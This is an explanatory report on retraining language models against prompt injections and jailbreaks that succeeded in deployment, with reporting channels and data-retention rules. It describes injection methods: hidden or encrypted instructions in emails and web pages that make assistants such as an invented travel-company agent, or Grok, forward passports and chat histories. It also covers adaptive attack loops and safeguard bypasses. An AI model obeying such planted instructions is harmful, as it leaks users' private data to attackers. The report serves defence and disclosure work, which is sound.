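# Retraining a Language Model on Attacks That Succeeded in Deployment: How It Works, Who Benefits, What It Costs and Who Is Responsible

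## What it means to retrain a model on attacks that worked

Adversarial retraining means training a language model further on attacks that succeeded against it, with each attack paired with the behaviour the developer wanted. A large language model is a program that writes text, and increasingly operates other software, by processing its input with billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and retraining adjusts them so that an input that used to produce the wrong behaviour produces the right one. Developers hope the retrained model will also resist similar attacks that nobody has recorded, which is harder to achieve.

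Retraining a model on attacks that worked is more than a narrow engineering matter because many companies build on a model that another firm trained. Such a company can't change the model's weights when it sees an attack succeed, and the firm that trained the model may never hear of the attack.

In an invented example, a travel company gives its staff an email assistant that can search the company mailbox, open attachments and send messages. A booking agent asks it to summarise a hotel supplier's latest email and draft a reply confirming the room dates. Someone has hidden instructions in that email where a human reader would not notice them. The assistant follows them, finds a customer's passport scan in the mailbox and forwards it to an address outside the company.

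Developers already test for something very close to this. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test in which the user asks for a summary of the last email, and the attack succeeds if the model emails the user's passport number to the attacker. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical in which an agent forwards tax documents.

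The travel company is the deployer, the company that builds a product on a model and runs that product for users. The model developer is the firm that trained the model and can change its weights. The model is called the underlying model, and thousands of other products may use it. One company can be both deployer and developer, as OpenAI is with Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent.

### Two attacks with different right answers

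The attack on the travel company was a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material the model reads make it act against its user's wishes. The booking agent did nothing wrong. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model do what its developer forbids. For example, an employee would be attempting a jailbreak if they put a request for a forged visa letter inside an elaborate story to get the model to write it.

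People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. Shi and colleagues classify jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection and call the email kind "indirect". In this report, "prompt injection" alone always means the email kind.

Injections work because the model receives the user's request and the supplier's email as one body of text, and current models do not reliably separate instructions they should trust from data they should only read. Training a model to avoid harmful content does little about this. Shi and colleagues point out that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction, because forwarding an attachment is a legitimate request.

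Retraining requires someone to decide what the model should have done, and the answer differs between a jailbreak and an injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) frames this as two yes-or-no checks on a finished run: whether the model carried out the attacker's task, and whether it carried out the user's. In a jailbreak these are the same task, so the model should refuse it. In an injection, the model should complete the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. An assistant that stops at the first suspicious line protects the passport scan but leaves the booking agent without a summary or a reply.

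If the model stopped whenever it found a planted instruction, anyone able to email the travel company could also stop the assistant from working. So the model has to ignore the planted instruction and still use the rest of the email, which contains the room dates. It can also warn the user of a potential attack, as the retrained Gemini 2.5 does in one example from Shi and colleagues.

Training a model on injections paired with refusals is likely to cause over-refusal, in which the model turns down or abandons legitimate requests because they resemble attacks.

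### Five places to fix the failure

The travel company can do a lot without changing the model. It can add to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places before every conversation, that the content of emails is information and never a command. This takes minutes, but it still relies on the same model that has just failed to tell information from commands.

An input filter is a separate program that scans incoming email and blocks or removes anything that looks like a planted instruction. It misses wording it does not recognise and occasionally blocks legitimate email from suppliers.

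Restricting the assistant's permissions is more reliable. If the assistant cannot open the passport folder, or cannot send attachments outside the company, an attacker who completely fools the model still cannot get the scan. But the assistant also can no longer send a passport scan to a hotel that has a good reason to request one. With a confirmation step, the assistant can still send the scan, but the booking agent must approve each outgoing message. This works as long as the booking agent reads the message before approving it. OpenAI recommends both approaches to Atlas users, advising them to keep the AI agent logged out of sites where the task does not need an account and to check carefully before confirming an email or a purchase.

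All four are outside safeguards, meaning protections around the model that leave its weights unchanged. They protect the travel company's product and nobody else's.

The fifth place is the weights, which only the model developer can change. Changing them affects everyone who uses the new version. If a law firm's contract reader and a clinic's scheduling tool call the same model, both get whatever resistance the retraining produced, even though neither has seen the supplier's email. They also get any side effects, such as the model treating ordinary documents as suspicious because they happen to contain instructions. A deployer that has pinned its version, meaning it keeps using an older one after a newer one comes out, gets neither the resistance nor the side effects until it switches.

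The five can be combined. OpenAI says it used newly discovered attacks to train a new version of the Atlas agent, which it then released to all Atlas users, and to improve the monitoring and instructions around the agent. Shi and colleagues consider training on attacks clearly insufficient by itself and want defences at every layer, down to the hardware. The travel company should probably cut the assistant's permissions the same day and also report the attack.

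### Measuring whether it worked

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the model does what the attacker wanted. These two denominators can give very different figures for the same test, so a rate means little without its denominator. The companion measure is benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the model completes without an attack. A model that refuses everything scores zero on both, so neither figure is much use alone. A third measure, added by He and colleagues, is utility under attack, the share of attacked tasks in which the model still finishes the user's job.

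A static test replays a fixed set of attacks written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended model responds and revises the attack. He and colleagues describe a common way to automate this with two more language models. One rewrites the planted text and the other scores how close the target came to obeying it, and the cycle can run for hundreds of attempts on a single task. They also warn that machine-learning papers often call an attacker "adaptive" merely for knowing which defence is in place, which is a weaker condition than seeing the model's responses and revising the attack.

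Suppose the developer behind the travel company's assistant compares its old and new models and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, static test, by task | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Utility under attack, same 200 tasks | 110 of 200 (55%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Benign utility, 200 clean tasks | 184 of 200 (92%) | 178 of 200 (89%) |
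| Attack success rate, adaptive test, by task (20 attempts each) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The last row shows that an attacker who may revise the email twenty times still gets the passport scan in two tasks out of five (40%), so the first row alone gives too favorable a picture. The adaptive test on the new model involved 50 × 20 = 1,000 attempts, and if 30 of them worked, the attack success rate by attempt is 3%. Both figures are correct, but the 40% is more relevant to someone worried about a persistent attacker. The new version also lost three points of benign utility, which would affect every deployer using it if the loss is real and not noise in a sample of 200.

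The gap between the static and adaptive rows is invented, but it illustrates a real pattern. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on their static set failed against slightly modified attacks. They use a different metric, the share of simulated secrets that the single most effective attack text extracts across conversations held back for testing. They also test the model without the safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products, so their rates don't measure the risk to a Gemini user.

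### Where the idea came from

The method is older than today's language models and began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and they named such inputs adversarial examples. A second network with a different design or different training data often misclassified the same altered image. They also trained a small network to read handwritten digits, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into its training data. Its error rate on ordinary test digits was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with a standard training aid, but this gain in ordinary accuracy is little evidence of resistance to attack.

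Finding adversarial examples had been slow, but a year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a method fast enough to produce new ones against the current state of the network throughout training. This made the network more resistant, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test attacks came from the same method as the training attacks, and the retrained network's average confidence on the examples it got wrong was still 81.4%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) described the procedure as a contest in which an inner search looks for the most damaging change to each input and an outer step adjusts the weights to resist it.

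With text, people wrote many of the attacks. For *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), researchers asked people to get offensive messages past a classifier, then trained it on the messages that got through. These messages contained less profanity than existing datasets, used more figurative language and negation, and relied more on world knowledge. The retrained classifiers resisted attacks better.

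Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tried to build a system that would never fail, as far as anyone could tell. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a model that continued short stories and a classifier meant to block any continuation in which a character came to harm. They attacked the classifier and retrained it in three rounds, first with examples that contractors wrote by hand, then with machine paraphrases of those, and then with examples that contractors made using a tool that suggested which words to swap. Contractors could still find new failures afterwards, but each took them an average of 26 minutes with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The retraining did not worsen performance on ordinary story continuations.

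In September of that year, Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. Retraining had not lowered the failure rate on randomly sampled text. A colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to write a description of a graphic death that the classifier scored as almost certainly harmless. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize telltale signs of their own attacks. The same could be true of any retraining on a narrow set of recorded attacks, including the travel company's.

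In *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) report experiments from 2022 in training GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model family, to resist prompt injection. They put tags around the user's input and trained the models to treat everything between the tags as data. In one training example, the task is to correct the grammar of a passage that contains an attack, and the right completion corrects the passage, attack included, without obeying it. The example trains the model to ignore the attack's instructions and finish the task, which is the right response to prompt injection, although the attacks here came through the user's own input box and not through a third party's email.

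Sandoval and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 31% of the time before training and almost never afterwards on the smaller models. The 31% matches Babbage, the worst of the three models they retrained; Ada and Curie started at 26% and 18%. All three fell to 0% for attacks that tried to replace the model's task. Attacks that tried to extract the hidden prompt rarely succeeded even before training, and Ada's rate stayed at 2.86%. They did not retrain Davinci, the largest model in the family, because it cost too much. The test was static, since it used the same attack framework before and after training, and they list poor generalisation to new attack patterns among the limits that later research exposed.

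All of this is history. The models are long out of date, and none of the percentages says how a current model would fare.

### The loop

For the travel company, the method has six steps. First, the deployer saves evidence of the successful attack in an attack record, which includes the full input, the model's actions, the model version and the harm. It then sends the record to the model developer, who must be willing to receive it. The developer turns the one supplier's email into many varied training examples and pairs each with what the assistant should have done, which in this case was to summarise the email, draft the reply and leave the passport scan alone. The developer trains the model on those examples, then tests it on ordinary work and on attacks that were not in the training set, preferably with an attacker who adapts. Finally, the developer releases a new version, and the travel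 company and every other deployer of that model decide whether to switch.

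## How an attack record reaches the model developer

When the same company runs the product and trains the model, an attack record doesn't have to leave the company. OpenAI, for instance, can imitate the tactics it sees in attacks and use them in its own testing and defences. The travel company, by contrast, has to give another firm a record that contains a customer's passport.

### From the first suspicion to a reply

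Someone first has to notice the attack. If the assistant forwards the passport scan and then writes the summary and draft reply as usual, the booking agent has no reason to suspect anything. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (Adversa AI, 2026) demonstrates a similar attack, in which a web page made Grok, xAI's chatbot, send a user's chat history to an outside address. The user saw no warning and confirmed nothing. Adversa, a security firm, advises companies to set alerts for suspicious sequences, such as an agent reading outside content and then contacting an unfamiliar address. It also advises them to keep a full trace of every tool call, because without one nobody can establish what the agent read before it acted.

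Next, the travel company has to work out whether the model or its own application failed. If the application pasted the supplier's email into the system prompt by mistake, the model was right to treat the text as instructions, and training it to ignore them would teach it to disregard legitimate system prompts. If the application clearly marked the email as outside content and the model obeyed it anyway, the model failed.

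Often both are at fault. Adversa blames the Grok leak on the software around the model, which let text from an unknown page trigger outgoing requests, and argues that companies can stop such attacks without changing the model. A developer could give the travel company the same answer, but restricting the assistant's permissions would not protect the law firm's contract reader.

The company then has to reproduce the attack. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same email can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The company can test it safely by replaying the case several times in a copy of the mailbox with outgoing mail switched off. If the attack succeeds in 7 of 20 replays, the measured attack success rate is 35% per attempt, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 57%.

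The developer will also replay the attack, and can easily miss one that rarely works. An attack that works one time in twenty has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of failing 20 replays in a row, and a developer that stops there will conclude there is nothing to fix.

The exact product also matters. In 2024, xAI said it could not reproduce a data leak that occurred reliably in Grok's iOS app but not in its web app, according to *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red.

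Once the travel company can reproduce the attack, it removes personal and confidential data from the record, picks a reporting channel and sends the record to the developer. Ideally, the developer replies with whether it reproduced the attack, on which model versions, and when a retrained version might come out. Without that information, the company can't tell when it is safe to relax the restrictions it put on the assistant. The developer must also check reports before training on them, since someone could send false ones to corrupt the training.

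### What goes into the record

A record is usable if someone at the developer who is unfamiliar with the incident can recreate the situation from it and reproduce the model's failure. A screenshot of the forwarded message would prove the harm, but it would not let anyone rerun the attack. The table shows the invented record for the email assistant, both as the travel company captured it and as the company sent it to the developer.

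| Part of the record | As captured | As sent |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact dated version, with the time of each call | Same version, times cut to the day |
| System prompt | Full text, including two managers' names and the company's refund limits | Same text, with invented names and limits |
| Tool definitions | Mailbox search, attachment opening and message sending, with every parameter | Unchanged |
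| User's request | Summarise the hotel's latest email and draft a reply confirming the dates | Same wording, with the hotel renamed |
| Supplier's email | Full source, including formatting and the hidden passage | Hidden passage and formatting untouched; sender's name, phone number and the attacker's address replaced |
| Everything else the model read | 14 emails from the search results and one customer's passport scan | 14 invented emails of similar length and a specimen passport |
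| Model's actions | Searched for passports, opened the scan, sent it outside the company, then wrote the summary and draft | Same actions in the same order, with the replacement names |
| Settings | Randomness setting, reasoning effort, length limit, and which filters were on | Unchanged |
| Success rate on replay | 7 of 20 attempts | 6 of 20 attempts, using the redacted material |
| Harm | A named customer's passport scan reached an unknown person | Same, without the customer's name |

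The model version is easy to overlook, because many deployers call a model by a general name that the developer can point to a newer version at any time. Adversa had a similar problem with a related attack on Google's Gemini. The attack's success rate fell sharply between June and August 2026, and Adversa could not tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

The record includes the tool definitions because they set out what the model could do. Without the tool that sends messages, the developer's copy of the assistant can't forward anything, and the attack will appear to fail. The record also includes the other 14 emails because a model may behave differently when it reads the hidden passage alone than when it reads it among a working day's mail.

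### What redaction can destroy

Redaction can remove the attack along with the private data. Suppose a hidden passage in an email tells an assistant to find a passport scan and send it to the attacker. A tool that converts emails to plain text may drop the formatting that hid the passage, or the passage itself. A tool that deletes every email address will delete the attacker's, leaving the assistant with nowhere to send the scan. If the company removes the scan without replacing it, the assistant will find nothing to send and stop, and the model will seem to the developer to resist the attack.

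Some material becomes unusable if anyone edits it. The planted instructions in the Grok demonstration were encrypted, and changing a single character would have made them impossible to decrypt. A reviewer also can't check encrypted text for personal data by reading it.

Black bars and "redacted" labels can also mislead the model during training if they appear in every attack example but not in ordinary ones. The model can learn to treat them as a sign of an attack, the same kind of shortcut that Redwood's team suspected in its classifier. Realistic substitutes are safer, provided that the same invented customer replaces the real one throughout. An attack that depends on matching a name in an email to a name on a passport will no longer work if the two replacements differ.

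The travel company can test whether redaction damaged the record by replaying the redacted version. A fall from 7 successes in 20 to 6 in 20 could easily be chance. But if the true rate is still 35%, the chance of no successes in 20 is about 1 in 5,500, so a result of zero would almost certainly mean that the redaction had broken something. The company would then have to restore details a few at a time, or build a fictional mailbox around the original hidden passage and send that.

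### What the developer already has, and may not use

The supplier's email passed through the developer's computers, so the developer may already have the evidence. If the travel company bought access directly, the developer often keeps the email for about a month, but it has usually promised not to train on it.

OpenAI does not train on data that businesses send through its API (the interface their software uses to call a model) unless they opt in. By default it keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which, with some exceptions, keeps their content out of these logs. OpenAI can withdraw this option for particular models, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.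 It may then keep content flagged by its classifiers and have people read it.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless an exception applies. If its classifiers flag a chat for violating its usage policy, it keeps the content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

Anthropic has stricter retention rules for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. Since June 2026 it has required 30-day retention for these models, even for customers who normally have zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models by November 2026, when the company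 was introducing an option for customers to hold the retained data in their own cloud storage.

Microsoft kept its staff from choosing Claude Fable 5 in internal versions of its coding assistant while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention rule, Free Press Journal reported. According to the same article, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data. The rule therefore helps Anthropic detect attacks but doesn't supply any training examples.

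Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* as of May 2026, Google did not use prompts, files or responses from paid use to improve its products. As of September 2025, Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for business customers, had its own abuse checks, in which authorised employees could assess flagged prompts and contact the customer about them. Google logged prompts only for customers on its standard terms who did not pay by invoice, and those customers could ask to opt out.

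These logs are also a weak source of attack records because their classifiers are meant to detect violations of the usage policy, and an assistant forwarding an attachment may appear to be doing its job. The logs also expire. If the attack took place on 3 March and the customer complained about a misused passport on 20 April, a 30-day log would have been deleted more than two weeks earlier.

Consumer products work differently. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* let individual users choose whether their chats help improve Claude. Even if a user opted out, Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team relies on. So developers have more freedom to learn from attacks on a personal chat account than from attacks on an assistant with access to a company's mailbox, where an injection can do more damage.

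### When the developer receives nothing

Many deployers rent a model through a cloud provider instead of buying it from the developer, which may then never see the traffic.

Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs many firms' models, is designed so that model developers can't see logs, prompts or outputs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer can't enter. AWS keeps some of the data for its own use. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, it stores all traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic requires that people be able to review this traffic, but under AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's staff do the review and Anthropic receives none of the content.

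When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers could turn on a setting to share data with the model's provider. InfoQ (2026) recommended that customers who had turned it on go back to zero retention. AWS now describes it as a legacy setting that shares no data.

On Microsoft Azure, whether the developer receives a customer's prompts depends on the model. Microsoft does not make prompts or outputs from what it calls Azure Direct Models, which include OpenAI's, available to OpenAI or any other provider. It keeps them for up to 30 days to check for abuse, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), and approved customers can get an exemption. Claude is not an Azure Direct Model. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Anthropic runs Claude on infrastructure it manages and processes the prompts itself, while Microsoft handles identity and billing. If one company buys Claude through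 Amazon and another buys it through Microsoft, only the second company's prompts would pass through Anthropic's systems.

A deployer can also download a model whose weights are public and run it on its own machines. The developer then receives an attack record only if the deployer sends it, and the deployer may have no contract with the developer or support desk to contact. The deployer can retrain its own copy if it has the skills and computing power, but no other user of the model would benefit.

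In all these cases, the travel company's own record may be the only one the developer will ever see.

### Privacy law and confidentiality

A deployer that is willing to share an attack record can't always do so legally. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose can reuse it only for a compatible purpose or on a separate legal basis, such as consent. If a customer supplied a passport scan to book a room, training another firm's model on it is a very different purpose.

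The regulation also distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's instructions. The travel company is the controller, and the developer is normally its processor. If the developer trains on the data for its own ends, it becomes a controller for that use and must justify that use itself. The booking agent's agreement to share the conversation isn't enough, because the passport belongs to someone else and the email contains details of the hotel's staff.

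The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary. Developers can plausibly argue that making a model harder to hijack falls under it. To train against this attack, the developer needs the hidden passage and the model's actions, but a specimen passport works as well as a real one. The argument therefore supports sending the redacted record far better than it supports sending the original.

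Training on personal data is riskier than storing it, because a developer can delete a log entry on request, but removing what a model has learned from it is much harder. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data can't automatically be considered anonymous. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data it may have picked up in training, which reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove the data from the model.

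Confidential business information raises similar problems under contract. The travel company's system prompt contains its refund limits, and the hotel may have sent its room rates in confidence.

### Choosing a channel

The travel company can send its record in several ways, and others can pass on evidence of the same weakness without it.

| Channel | Who sees the material | Whether the developer may train on it |
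|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | The company that runs the product | At Anthropic, yes |
| Support contact | Support staff and anyone they forward it to | Depends on the contract |
| Bug bounty | The security team and often an outside platform | Depends on the programme's rules |
| Coordinated disclosure | The developer first, the public later | By agreement, until publication |
| Sharing among developers | The participating companies | Depends on their agreement |
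| Public attack competition | The organisers and sponsors, sometimes everyone | Usually, under the entry rules |

A feedback button works badly for reporting prompt injection, though it seems the easiest method. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a business user rates a conversation in one of Anthropic's own products, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It leaves out raw content from connectors, which link the model to services such as online drives, unless someone copied that content into the chat. In the travel company's case, this could exclude the supplier's email, so the developer would see that the assistant forwarded a passport but not why. If the travel company built its assistant on the API, any thumbs-down button in it belongs to the travel company, and the developer receives the feedback only if someone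 passes it on.

Anthropic also has a programme through which businesses can volunteer data for training. It accepts only sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, and only if the business bought the tool directly from Anthropic, so data from an email assistant doesn't qualify.

The remaining routes are a support contact and a security report. A support contact suits a customer with an account manager, who can settle in writing what the developer may do with the record. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, but the developer sets its scope and may exclude failures of the model. Adversa did not report its Gemini attack to Google because jailbreaks fell outside Google's disclosure programme. xAI directs prompt injections and jailbreaks to its AI safety team, and product security bugs to a bounty programme on HackerOne. The passport theft looks like both kinds of problem, so the travel company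 would do well to report it through both channels.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. The prospect of publication puts pressure on the developer to respond, but a deployer that depends on the model and has just lost a customer's passport may be reluctant to publish anything.

Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help when the same email fools several firms' models. But a travel company is not a member, so it must still get its record to one first.

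Competitions avoid the privacy problem by inviting people to attack invented targets, so there is no customer data to redact. In LLMail-Inject, run by Microsoft with academic partners, contestants tried to make a simulated email assistant send messages its user had not asked for, and the organisers published more than 200,000 of the attempts. But contestants attack the scenario the organisers built, and criminals may choose different targets and methods.

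### A report that went unanswered

A record can stall even when one company both trains the model and runs the chatbot, as xAI does with Grok. Adversa AI reported a flaw in Grok to xAI and its bounty programme on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August, and on 19 August, 77 days after the first report, it could still make the attack work. It had received no answer to its August messages when it published its findings on 20 August without the working attack text.

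This timeline comes from Adversa, which sells software meant to stop such attacks. Adversa demonstrated a theft but did not claim to have found a victim. Still, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also described Grok as leaking data at the time of publication. In the earlier case, from 2024, the original attack on the iOS app stopped working after a few weeks, but the researcher found a way around the change. Embrace The Red recounts that xAI then closed the ticket, saying the flaw had no practical impact, while the new version of the attack still worked.

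Amazon was treated very differently when it reported, the same summer, a way past the safeguards meant to stop Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 from helping to exploit software flaws. The US government then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, and Anthropic says it has blocked the technique. Amazon is one of the world's largest companies and resells Anthropic's models. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a travel company reporting one stolen passport would probably be treated more like Adversa than like Amazon.

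### Proposals for a better system

Software security had the same difficulties decades ago and developed standard forms, deadlines and coordinators to deal with them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose doing the same for general-purpose AI. They want a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce and rank the flaws, and rules of conduct for researchers testing models. They call on developers to run broad disclosure programmes and to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. They also want shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone the flaw affects, because attacks that work on one developer's model often work on another's.

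A broad scope would have given Adversa a reason to tell Google about the Gemini attack. A standard form would help the travel company, whose staff probably wouldn't think to record a randomness setting because they have never heard of one. Shared routing matters most when a deployer rents its model through a cloud provider, because the deployer may not know whether to contact the provider, the developer or both.

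None of this would make a developer respond to a report, and the proposal relies largely on voluntary adoption and sets aside the question of a legal duty to report. Sending reports to more companies is also dangerous, because each company that receives the supplier's email has a working attack on a model that nobody has retrained yet. Whoever routes the reports would have to decide who gets the full text and who gets only a warning.

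## Building a training set from a few recorded attacks

If the developer trained the model only on the travel company's redacted record, the model would probably learn to resist the supplier's email and little else. Training strengthens the model's reliance on any pattern that separates the attack from ordinary work, and a single email contains many. The model could learn to distrust the hotel's name, the wording of the hidden passage or any email that mentions a passport, but the next attacker will name a different hotel and use different words. The model could miss the trick, which is that outside text contained an instruction the user never gave.

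Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured mistakes of this kind in open models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, before and after training with two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. The attack examples in such training data mostly follow a few handwritten patterns. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, the original Llama 3 refused 4% of the second questions. After StruQ training, it refused 90% of the second questions but only 6% of the first. This is probably because the attacks in the training data tended to come late in the prompt, so the model learned to treat whatever came late as an attack.

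Adding a single word that is common in attacks also raised false refusals, by as much as 50%, while adding a random technical term did not. Accuracy on subjects missing from the training data fell by up to 40%. A standard test would have missed these problems because the retrained models rejected the standard attacks very well.

### Turning one record into thousands of examples

The developer can prevent many of these shortcuts by varying everything about the record except the trick. The table shows how it might do this for the email assistant.

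| What changes | In the record | In the variants | What the model might learn if this never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task | Summarise an email and draft a reply | Translate a contract, compare two quotes, find an invoice | Only summaries are risky |
| Tool the attacker misuses | Sending email | Sharing a file, editing a calendar entry, filling in a web form | Attacks always end in an email |
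| Private data | Passport scan | Card number, home address, password-reset code | Only passports need protection |
| Disguise | Hidden formatting | A fake system notice, a legal footer, another language | Visible text is safe |
| Position | End of the email | Opening line, middle of a table, attachment | The end of a document is suspicious |
| Names and addresses | One hotel, one outside address | Hundreds of invented ones | That hotel is dangerous |

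Combining 12 tasks, 10 tools, 8 kinds of private data and 15 disguises gives 14,400 combinations, even without changing any names. Some make no sense, such as an attack that needs a calendar in a product without one, and the developer does not need to use them all.

A language model can write the variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a model summarise how a recorded jailbreak worked, then write a new one in the same style with a different harmful aim. They made 1,000 such attempts for each jailbreak strategy. Starting from one recorded example per strategy, their best method cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15-fold on altered versions of them. That method trained a filter to screen incoming prompts and did not change the underlying model's weights, so the results give good reason to expand a record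 of attacks but don't show how well a retrained model would do.

### Google DeepMind's procedure for Gemini 2.5

In May 2025, Shi and colleagues described how they built a training set to make Gemini 2.5 more resistant to prompt injection. They generated the attacks themselves, but a developer with a record of real attacks could start from those and follow the same three steps.

They began with a large, varied set of invented conversations. Each contains standing instructions with a list of tools, up to ten turns of realistic conversation and some private information. Each ends with a request that makes the model fetch outside content, such as the user's latest email. They varied the conversations to teach the model a general defence rather than a reaction to one setting.

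The second step was to find attacks to plant in the fetched content. Three automated search methods repeatedly revised a candidate text according to how close the model came to obeying it. They scored each candidate on a random batch of conversations, which favoured attacks that worked in many contexts. The researchers also varied the attacker's email address so that no attack depended on a particular one. They then had another model adapt the successful attacks to new situations, which produced many thousands more in a wide range of writing styles. Only attacks that made the model follow the malicious command went on to the next step, because the model learns little from attacks it already ignores.

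The researchers then needed a correct response to each successful attack. To get one, they ran the model on the same attack with a warning after the fetched content not to expose the user's private information. A separate model checked each response against the user's request, without seeing the fetched content. A response that sent a passport number to a stranger when the user had asked for a summary would fail this check. The researchers kept only responses that did what the user had asked and ignored the planted command.

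The finished examples pair the request, the private data and the attack with the safe response. Shi and colleagues don't list the warning as part of these examples, so the model presumably learns to behave as if someone had warned it. A permanent warning would be cheaper than retraining, but it could interfere when a user wants to share private data with someone they trust.

If an attack succeeds even with the warning in place, this procedure yields no safe response to train on, so the most powerful attacks may be missing from this part of the training set. Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. That method needs no prepared response, so it could cover some of the missing attacks.

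Suppose the developer of the travel company's model tries 3,000 of its 14,400 combinations, and 900 of them fool the current model. With the warning, the model resists 800 of the 900, and 700 of those responses pass the check, so one email yields 700 usable training examples. The 100 attacks that succeed despite the warning are worth examining, since the model handles them worst.

### Why the model writes its own corrections

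The developer could instead pay people to write 700 perfect replies, but the model would learn everything those replies have in common, including their length, tone and layout. If the writers preferred short summaries, the retrained model might start giving short summaries to the law firm and the clinic, even though neither asked for a change.

Shi and colleagues therefore kept the corrected responses as close as possible to what the model would ordinarily produce, to reduce the risk of making it worse at other work. When the model writes the corrected response itself, the summary reads like its usual ones. The main difference from the failed run is that the passport stays where it is, so training has little else to change. But the examples also keep the model's ordinary flaws. If it tends to get room dates wrong, a filter that checks whether the model obeyed the attacker may miss those errors.

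### Keeping the test separate

Shi and colleagues used different tools, conversations and private data in the training and test sets. If the same passport numbers or conversations had appeared in both, a model could have done well by memorising them. For the two tools they report on, they trained on attacks that misused email and left the calendar attacks for testing. This mattered because the strongest attack still succeeded far more often through the calendar than through email.

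When a developer starts from one record, all its examples descend from the same email. If it shuffles the 700 examples and sets 100 aside for testing, the test set will be full of near-copies of the training examples. It should instead hold out whole categories, such as every attack that uses the calendar or every attack on card numbers. A second real record that it never uses to generate examples would make an even better test.

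### Learning from real conversations

Automated search starts from what its designers give it, and people who attack chatbots for their own reasons may come up with different attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, collected jailbreak tactics from two public sets of real conversations between chatbots and users who had not been asked to attack them.

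The researchers started with conversations flagged by a moderation tool and kept about 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly trained model. They read about 200 by hand and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 separate the plain request in each remaining prompt from the tactics wrapped around it. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into roughly 5,700 distinct tactics.

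Once a developer has separated a tactic from its original request, it can attach that tactic to any other request. The researchers had language models rewrite new harmful requests using two to seven tactics at a time, and discarded rewrites that were off topic or no longer harmful. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 262,000 prompts with responses. The developer in the travel example can analyse its record in the same way, by separating what the attacker wanted from the tactics used in the email.

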